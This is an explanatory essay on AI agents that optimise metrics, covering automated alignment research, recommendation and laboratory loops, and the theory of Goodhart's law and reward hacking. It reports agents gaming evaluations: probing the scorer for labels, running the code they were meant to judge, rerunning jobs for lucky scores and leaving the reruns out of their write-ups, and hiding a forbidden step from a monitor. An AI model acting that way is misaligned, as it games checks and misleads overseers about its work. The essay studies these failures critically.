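In two studies at Anthropic, agents worked on research questions in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This problem is an analogue of a future one, in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

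The metric was performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, and shared findings on a forum. Each agent started from a different broad research direction, because agents without a starting direction soon converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly. The experiment cost about $18,000. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared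 with 0.23 for two of the researchers, who had spent seven days tuning four published methods.

That comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The two researchers were tuning existing methods and had far less time. The agents could also submit predictions for the test items as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they were optimising directly against the test set.

They gamed it in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

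- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often right.
- They tried many random seeds, kept the model with the luckiest one and used it to train the next.
- They extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing a single prediction and checking whether PGR rose or fell. They saved this for the five items they were least sure of.
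- They ran the code they were supposed to judge, which gave them the labels without any help from the teacher or the student.

Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely low, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. With any practical cap, the agents used the same tricks and budgeted their submissions more carefully. Wen and colleagues had chosen the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game.

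The researchers then applied two of the agents' ideas to the mathematics and coding tasks, allowing new settings but no changes to the method. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where it depended on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not got good enough predictions from the larger model, and they tried only one way of doing so. The failure doesn't rule out the method, but an almost perfect score on two small models was little evidence of whether it would work in production.

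The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had a stronger design. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods and used each one to train a small model for about half an hour.

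Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't get a good score while neglecting one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance on three tests of general ability. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test items, which made it much harder to extract labels one by one.

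The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on a held-out benchmark. The methods that the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised against only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

The study also compared the agents with 28 alignment researchers, who each spent up to eight hours on proposals covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the researchers never saw any results and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 that had been scored. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A more informative finding may be that agents who started from a human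 idea did no better than agents who chose their own.

This time the approach also worked on a large model. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best method used just over 2,000 training examples. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and their tests of general ability could have missed some damage.

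A monitoring model still found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

### Refining old methods and finding new ones

A common explanation for this pattern is that agents refine existing methods well but rarely find new ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this explanation by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group chose a recent paper on self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the paper to invent a training method that would bring as large a gain as SDPO. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no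 internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's figure would be 35% without an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get higher scores by chance. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out.

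The agents also had trouble making a known idea work, so a lack of new ideas can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both released later, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra started from a partial reconstruction of SDPO and got the highest score of any model, but it didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text, it did not reach the original score. Similarly, Prime Intellect's agents dropped new optimisers before tuning them.

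Open-ended research also requires deciding what would count as an answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts such work with the narrow, easily verified tasks on which agents have made progress. In the test on unpublished papers described earlier, the agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected the results on both research questions.

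Most human work on the speedrun is refinement too, which complicates the comparison with human inventiveness. Muon, which a human contestant invented, cut training time by 21% in one step, but according to METR, no single contribution since January 2025 has cut it by more than 8%. Good refinement can also beat the best human work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI-written GPU kernel that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

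Agents sometimes find something new. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Novelty depends partly on what the optimisation loop rewards. An ordinary loop gives agents little reason to look for new ideas, since a well-tuned old method usually beats an untuned new one at first. In work on flattery, 98% of the methods that Anthropic's agents proposed used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas, though a model's rating is weak evidence that an idea is new. The novel methods sometimes performed better as well.

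Newer models have weakened the explanation, mainly because they are better at running and judging experiments. Fable 5 got much further than older models without finding a new method, and Sonnet 5 succeeded on a large model where the April method had failed. Epoch's test can't show whether the latest models are more inventive, because Astra and Fable 5.1 probably already had the answer. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

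AI research may speed up a great deal even if agents rarely invent new methods. METR also examined Anthropic's research and estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That estimate covers everything AI does at the company, including ordinary programming, so it doesn't show how much came from optimisation loops or from new ideas. Outsiders can't easily work that out, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

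## Which problems outside computing can agents optimise?

Recommendation systems and laboratory experiments are the best-tested uses of the loop outside computing. A recommendation system is still software, but its goal depends on what people buy or watch, and a laboratory loop gets its scores from real chemicals or cells. The table compares both with six other domains, whose entries are mostly extrapolated from how long results take in each field and the consequences of a failed trial.

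| Domain | Time per trial | Cost per trial | Quality of the proxy | Can people undo a bad trial? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and advertising | Minutes to days on past data, days to weeks with users | Under a dollar to hundreds of dollars on past data | Fair, and live tests can check it | Mostly | Small live gains at YouTube, large offline gains at Amazon |
| Laboratory experiments | Hours to days | Mainly materials | Good for the quantity measured, weaker for other uses | Yes, apart from materials and accidents | Protein production 40% cheaper |
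| Industrial control | Minutes to days | Low in a simulator, high if equipment breaks | Good for energy and output, poor for rare accidents | Within safe limits | Extrapolation from data-centre cooling |
| Logistics | Seconds in a simulator, days on the road | Low in a simulator, late deliveries on the road | Good for distance and cost | Mostly | Extrapolation from job scheduling in data centres |
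| Trading and pricing | Seconds on past data, weeks or more live | Low on past data, possible losses live | Poor once the market reacts | Not the losses | Economic forecasts, with mixed results on later data |
| Clinical care | Weeks to years | High, including harm to patients | Varies by illness | Often not | Extrapolation |
| Schooling | A term to many years | High, including pupils' time | Partial, since tests miss much of the goal | Not the lost time | Extrapolation |
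| Public policy | Years | Very high | Disputed | Rarely in full | Extrapolation |

### Amazon's book recommendations

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial of Karpathy's loop, with more than 220 experiments on two systems for recommending books at Amazon. An experiment on System A took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors and cost about 760 times as much as one on System B, which took 6 to 52 minutes on a single processor.

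System A turns each book into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, so that books the same customers tend to buy get similar lists. The metric was Recall@6. For each purchase in the test data, the evaluator finds the six books with the most similar embeddings and checks whether the customer's next purchase is among them:

Recall@6 = purchases where the next book is among the six / all purchases tested.

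Engineers spent four working weeks building a version that scored 3.79%. The agents' best version scored 6.90%, or 1.82 times as high, but that was on the best of 11 test dates. The safer figure to quote is the average over all 11 dates, which was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' score.

An agent that could change only settings and the model's architecture reached 3.73%, no better than the engineers. It reached 4.17% when it could rewrite the whole script. The larger gains came after the team added two more agents, one to repair each script before it ran and one to suggest a new direction whenever progress stalled. But the team added them one at a time, so some of the improvement may come from running more trials.

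The agent also fixed a problem it had not been asked to look at. The engineers' version covered only about 17% of the books, because the rest had no record of being bought with other books. During an experiment on something else, the agent proposed making embeddings for those books from their text, which raised coverage 5.8-fold. It noticed the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

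System B gives each book a sequence of codes, rather like a library shelf mark. Books that share the first code belong to the same broad cluster, and books that share the first two belong to the same smaller cluster within it. Its metric, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books in a cluster are:

weighted coherence = 0.5 × *L*1 + 0.3 × *L*2 + 0.2 × *L*3,

where *L*1, *L*2 and *L*3 are the average similarities within clusters at the first three levels. The hand-tuned version scored 0.348 and the best later version 0.735. The agent got to 0.691 in the first phase of the search. The final rise followed a researcher's decision to combine data on what books contain with data on how customers behave.

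Five kinds of failure recurred:

- Infrastructure fragility. Trials crashed or timed out for reasons unrelated to the idea under test, including 18% of those on System A. In one System B run, 11 trials in a row failed because the evaluator couldn't finish within its ten-minute limit, and the agent carried on until a person stepped in.
- Memory decay. The agents repeated experiments that had already failed. One tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions said that this caused overfitting and told it not to try again.
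- Stagnation. The agents kept making tiny changes after an approach had stopped producing gains. One run spent five trials in a row on the same design, with scores that barely moved.
- Cost asymmetry. The agents chose experiments without weighing the likely gain against the cost. They treated a 15-hour run on several processors much like a half-hour run on one.
- Metric fixation. The agent pursued the metric without questioning whether it was the right one.

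Metric fixation did the most damage to System B's results. The agent found that it could raise coherence by making more codes available, which split the books into smaller clusters whose books were more alike. But at the deeper levels many clusters shrank to a single book, leaving customers who browsed them nothing else to read. The researchers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable. The agent had also enlarged the set of codes during the first phase, so part of the jump from 0.348 to 0.691 may have come from the same effect.

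None of the 15 runs met the targets for coherence, genre purity and typical cluster size all at once. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflict, and a researcher designed a separate step to process the clusters afterwards. They may be right, but 150 trials by an agent that forgets its failures and gets stuck do not prove that no solution exists.

Chandran and colleagues also say that System A couldn't suffer from metric fixation because it had only one metric, but that seems wrong. A single metric can miss part of the goal just as easily, and then there is no second metric to reveal the gap. Recall@6 didn't account for the 83% of books that the engineers' version left out. Preventing the agents from editing the evaluator, which the researchers describe as a protection against gaming, didn't stop System B's agent from gaming the metric.

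### From past purchases to live customers

Amazon's results are offline scores calculated from existing data. They don't show whether customers who see the new recommendations buy more books or like them better. Past purchases also depend partly on what the old system recommended, so a new system can score lower for making good suggestions that past customers never saw. Trials with customers were still under way when Chandran and colleagues wrote their paper.

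YouTube has tested agents' changes to its recommendation system on live users. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe two loops, one fast and one slow. In the fast loop, an agent proposes changes to the video-ranking model and scores these changes on logged data. In the slow loop, another agent picks the best candidates, tries each on a share of real traffic and waits for the results. Both agents read the same journal of past experiments, so they can learn which gains on logged data failed to appear with real users.

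The system ran roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers, and its language-model use cost about $20,000 over six months. Wang and colleagues report seven changes to one main part of the site. Four produced statistically significant gains of 0.05% or 0.06% in a YouTube-wide metric, and six produced significant gains of 0.09% to 0.21% in a metric for that part of the site. On average, the agents' changes did better on the YouTube-wide metric than 64% of the changes that engineers had launched in the previous six months.

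An 82% gain in Recall@6 can't be compared directly with a 0.06% gain in a live metric, because the two metrics measure different things, but Amazon's customer trials are unlikely to show a gain near 82%.

Engineers at YouTube still supply the initial research idea and review the final results. They also set guardrail metrics, which are secondary measurements that must stay within a limit regardless of the main one. These matter more because one of the agents rewrites the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model should aim for, and so in effect chooses the proxy. The live test is the main check on that choice, but it also measures engagement, which may differ from what viewers value.

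*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, deals with research cycles of three to seven days. Its system works on several ideas at once and keeps written playbooks of what has failed, which addresses the forgetting that Amazon saw. It normally pauses for a person to choose the idea, review the code, approve the training run and review the results, but its autonomous mode skips all four steps. *RankEvolve* (2026) works on a problem that needs far fewer resources, evolving the formulas that rank documents in a text search. It started from two standard formulas, and the evolved formulas showed promising results on other collections of documents.

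Other teams have had the same problems as Amazon. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking and repeated attempts at failed ideas in more than 40 training runs on a production model at Google. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) evolved ranking programs for travel search at a cost of about ten dollars per 50 trials. Their first attempt seemed to work, but a held-out test showed that almost all of the gain was noise. They had let the agent change only the training objective, which left too little room for improvement. When they let it change the whole program, the evolved program beat a well-tuned standard method on 60,000 held-out searches. They now compare the room for improvement with the noise in the score before spending anything on a language model.

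### Laboratory experiments

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a loop to make protein more cheaply. Cell-free protein synthesis makes protein without living cells, in a mixture of chemicals, DNA and lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe each round as follows:

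1. GPT-5 designs a batch of plates, each holding 78 different mixtures with four copies of each.
2. A program checks that the laboratory can carry out each design.
3. Robots combine the ingredients and leave the plates for about 20 hours.
4. An instrument measures how much protein each mixture has made. The test protein glows green, which makes it easy to measure.
5. GPT-5 receives the results, writes up its conclusions and designs the next batch.

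Six rounds over six months covered 29,527 mixtures. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published method ($698), and its yield was 27% higher.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols and prepared the ingredients. After the first results varied too much between copies, they changed several stock solutions. They also bought new chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested. Halfway through, they switched to a different DNA design, improved the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but because these changes happened at about the same time, the experiment can't show how much of the jump came from GPT-5.

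The cost figures suggest that GPT-5's share of the saving was smaller than the headline implies. A litre of the published mixture cost $1,676, and a litre of the new one costs about $1,283. Only about $65 of that saving, or a sixth, came from the chemicals GPT-5 was varying. The rest came from using less lysate and DNA, and the laboratory's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both. But GPT-5's mixtures had to keep the yield up with less of each, so it may have contributed more than a sixth of the benefit.

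The gain may also be partly specific to the test protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test.

An optimisation loop can work with far fewer trials if a classical optimiser chooses them. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a language model sets up and supervises the search while Bayesian optimisation picks the experiments. The system raised the yield of a chemical process from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. In another search, it detected and corrected a measurement fault midway, but its final result was just outside the target range.

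*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that tests hypotheses rather than maximising a score. A program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast for patterns and turns the patterns into hypotheses, such as that extra arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine. A language model designs an experiment for each hypothesis, and robots grow the yeast and measure the result.

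Tests of nine hypotheses about how well yeast would resist a stress gave three results in the predicted direction, three in the opposite direction and three that were inconclusive. One of the successful hypotheses was that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. The system had formed that hypothesis from an earlier experiment's data, so it completed a full cycle of learning from its own results.

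People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes moved plates, and carried files between machines that weren't on the same network. They also reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) quotes the senior author, Ross King, as saying that human scientists "remain essential for defining research priorities".

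Other laboratory systems have similar limits. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robots and instruments, but people designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each step had met its criteria. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), agents found a promising temperature range for growing a material but tried each condition only once, so small differences among the best results may be due to chance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that such systems automate parts of research within a limited set-up but are not yet general scientists that can work unattended.

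### Where the loop is likely to stall

Industrial control and logistics look like the easiest domains outside computing for agents to optimise. A factory's sensors report energy use and output within minutes, and a delivery company can score a new set of routes on last month's orders in seconds. The factory would need a simulator or strict operating limits, because some bad trials destroy equipment. In logistics, agents would have to improve on solvers that are already very good.

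Trading strategies are hard to optimise. Agents can test them quickly and cheaply on past data, but strategies that fit the past often fail later, as one of Shin's forecasting programs did. A large enough trade also moves the price.

In clinical care, schooling and public policy, many of the outcomes that matter take years. They can also take an enormous number of people to measure. Suppose doctors want to know whether a new treatment plan cuts deaths within five years from 10% to 9%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of patients needed in each group is about

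*n* = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500.

A search over 700 such plans would need more than nine million patients and would take five years to produce its first score. YouTube can detect a change of 0.06% because it has billions of users and its metrics move within weeks.

Some trials can't be repeated. A school can't teach the same children the same year twice. It can try the next method on another class, but the children will be different and the teacher may be too. A country that raises its pension age gets a single result, which also reflects everything else that happened to its economy in those years.

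People may also disagree about what to maximise. One parent wants a school to raise exam results, another wants happier children, and a third cares most about the pupils who are furthest behind. The loop needs a single number to maximise, or at least fixed limits on the other measures, so somebody has to set the weights or limits. Amazon's researchers could choose weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for their book clusters without upsetting anyone. A faster search doesn't settle the political argument over a school or a national budget, because most of that argument is about the weights.

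### Will simulators and short-term proxies help?

Optimists reply that better simulators and faster proxies will let agents optimise in these domains too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and automated laboratories as a way to remove it. Stored results can also replace some experiments. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) tests agents on scientific campaigns mostly by giving them measurements from published experiments, so it doesn't need a laboratory.

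The reply is convincing where people can check the proxy. Google could compare its data-centre simulator with the live system, and YouTube finds out within weeks whether an offline gain is real. If the outcome is ten years away, people can't check the proxy against it until then, and by that time the loop may have made thousands of choices based on the proxy. Researchers can test the proxy on old records, but those records cover treatments and policies already tried, and the search is meant to find new ones.

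Even a proxy close to the goal can rank the best candidates badly. OpenAI and Ginkgo searched for mixtures in small plates, then tested the leading ones in larger tubes, which let in more oxygen. Among the six finalists, the mixture with the highest yield in plates came fifth in tubes, and the one that came first in tubes had been last in plates. This is weak evidence, because there were only six mixtures and the measurements were noisy. But the two tests used the same ingredients in different containers, and many proxies are much further from their goals, such as blood tests for a longer life or test scores for a good education.

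Simulators of people also rely on assumptions about how people respond, whereas engineers know a server's rules because they wrote them. A search for the best policy in a simulated classroom or economy will therefore favour policies that do well under the simulator's assumptions, whether or not those assumptions are true.

The reply works better for smaller problems within these domains. For example, a clinic could let an agent improve its appointment reminders. The clinic would know within weeks whether fewer patients missed appointments, it could go back to the old wording the same day, and hardly anyone would dispute the goal.

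## Why does a metric drift from the goal when it is pushed hard?

At first, the number of missed appointments is a fair measure of how well a clinic's reminders work. But if an agent spends weeks pushing the number down, part of the drop may come from reminders so stern that patients stop booking. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. He warned that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a line quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The better-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

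How much harm this drift does depends on why the metric and the goal differ. It also depends on the pressure, which is how many candidates the loop tries, or how long it trains a model, before it selects a result.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Suppose a delivery firm wants satisfied customers, and an agent rewrites its dispatch rules to shorten the average time from order to delivery. All four mechanisms could affect the firm:

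- Regressional. Speed and satisfaction go together only loosely. The fastest rules are fast partly in ways that customers don't care about, such as bringing a parcel at nine instead of eleven to someone who is out all day. Satisfaction therefore improves less than the delivery times suggest.
- Extremal. Customers like somewhat faster deliveries, but the very fastest ones require drivers to throw parcels over fences. The link between speed and satisfaction held in the range the firm had seen and breaks outside it.
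- Causal. The firm's fastest depots have its happiest customers, but only because experienced drivers work there. Making new drivers hurry shortens delivery times without giving them that experience.
- Adversarial. Drivers whose pay depends on speed mark parcels as delivered while they are still in the van.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes a real case of adversarial drift. The French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. An optimisation loop can cause similar drift even if no driver is dishonest, because it would keep a dispatch rule that improved the metric by closing orders early.

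### How much of a high score is real?

The effect of the regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each candidate's metric *M* is its true value *G* plus an error *E*, where *G* and *E* are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). *M* then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

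Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true value to expect behind such a score. When both averages are zero, it is

expected *G* = *M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)).

Both variances are 1 here, so the winner's expected true value is half its score, or 2.3.

| Candidates tried | Winner's metric | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
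|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

This is the winner's curse again, except that the error is a lasting property of the candidate, so repeating the measurement doesn't remove it. For example, a rule that delivers parcels early to empty houses does so every week, so a second week of measurement would overrate it too.

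Half of every winning score is error, but the winner's true value still rises as the search grows. If this error were the only cause of drift, a loop's measured progress would be larger than its real progress, but searching longer would never do harm.

### When a few errors are enormous

The result is very different if an error can occasionally be huge. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. Financial returns have a heavy tail, whereas human heights have a light one and never come near ten metres.

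Now suppose the true values are the same, but the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is then typically about 38, while the best true value is only about 3. The candidate with the largest error usually wins, and because errors are independent of true values, it is hardly better than a random pick. The winner's true value averages about 0.1, compared with 2.3 before, and a longer search brings that average closer to zero.

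*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. It considers the candidates that score above a threshold as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of these candidates approaches the average for all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, their average true value grows without limit.

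When training language models, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This safeguard also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, because the model can reach any average score for almost no penalty by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the error's tail determines which applies. The example above shows the weak form, since the true value never drops below average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal and construct a heavy-tailed example in which over-optimisation occurs.

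Heavy tails may not explain the failures that researchers have seen in language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to score text as a person would, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They suspect the failures occur because error and true value are related. If large errors occur only among candidates of average quality, the highest scores in a long enough search will all go to average candidates, even when the errors have light tails and average out to zero.

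When an agent writes code, the errors in its metric may have heavier tails than a reward model's errors do. For example, if the metric is a program's speed, one bug in the timer can make a program that does nothing look a thousand times faster.

### What the metric leaves out

The delivery firm also cares about things its metric omits, such as undamaged parcels and rested drivers, and these compete with speed for the same working hours. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a situation like this, where a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but the metric includes only *J* of them. They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one that the metric includes, and get a higher score.

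Their example is a website that values four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The metric includes only revenue and quality. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero:

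| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Metric | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The metric rises throughout. Total value also rises at first, because revenue and quality were too low, but it ends below where it started.

A second theorem shows that the loss can be as large as you like. It needs several assumptions:

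- More of each attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited, so nobody can keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another.
- These trades eventually cost more than they bring, for example because each extra unit is worth less than the last.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these assumptions, it makes no difference which search algorithm the agent uses or which attributes the metric includes, as long as the metric stays fixed and leaves something out.

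A metric can also miss harm when it averages results. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes "inversions", in which the overall score favours a candidate that damages an important part of the system. For example, a dispatch rule could shorten the average delivery time by serving cities a little faster and remote villages much later.

Correcting the metric regularly can prevent the decline, but only under further assumptions. In the worst case, an agent destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider an agent that wastes nothing and lowers omitted attributes only to raise the ones in the metric. At each correction, the person puts into the metric the *J* attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources.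 If the agent makes only small changes between corrections, every round increases the total value until the *J* + 1 most valuable attributes add the same value per unit of resources.

If the agent can also hold constant every attribute the metric omits, a similar procedure leads to the best possible state. But the person must know which attributes matter most at each moment and correct the metric faster than the agent changes the world. The delivery firm would have to notice its drivers' exhaustion before many of them quit.

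### Why almost every simplified metric is hackable

It would be easier to find a simplified metric that is safe to push as far as possible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that in their setting this is almost never possible. They call a metric and a goal hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions), *π* and *π*′, such that

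*J*metric(*π*) < *J*metric(*π*′) and *J*goal(*π*) > *J*goal(*π*′),

where *J* is the total reward to expect from a policy. Switching from *π* to *π*′ then raises the metric and lowers the goal. If no such pair exists, the metric and the goal are unhackable.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A metric that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. That metric sometimes gives a better plan and a worse one the same score, but it never scores the worse plan higher.

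This stops being true once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time is worth 1.5 but scores only 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable metric must rank policies exactly as the goal does, unless the metric or the goal gives them all the same score. This holds whenever the set of policies includes a continuous range in every direction, as the set of all randomised policies does. Mixing two policies at random mixes their rewards in the same proportions, so if the metric and the goal differ on how much better one policy is than another, they will also differ on whether some mixture is better than another policy.

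When the list of policies is finite, unhackable simplified metrics exist under certain conditions, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects. This applies to a loop that chooses among a fixed list of programs, but its owners may still have picked a metric that can be hacked.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single misranked pair makes a metric hackable, even if no search would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test that fits optimisation loops better. It defines hacking as the optimised policy doing worse on the goal than the policy it started from.

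### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the goal and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers against them in two ways. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning trains the model to give high-scoring answers more often.

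They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With *d* = √KL, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and *β* reflects how strongly the proxy's errors count as pressure grows. As *d* increases, the proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score rises at first, then peaks and falls. For best-of-*n*, the gold score follows an upside-down parabola that peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at *d* = *α*/*β*. For reinforcement learning, the gold score falls more gently after its peak.

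Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. That increase raises the optimisation pressure, *d*, only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. The researchers attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may still score longer answers higher when they have become far too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model.

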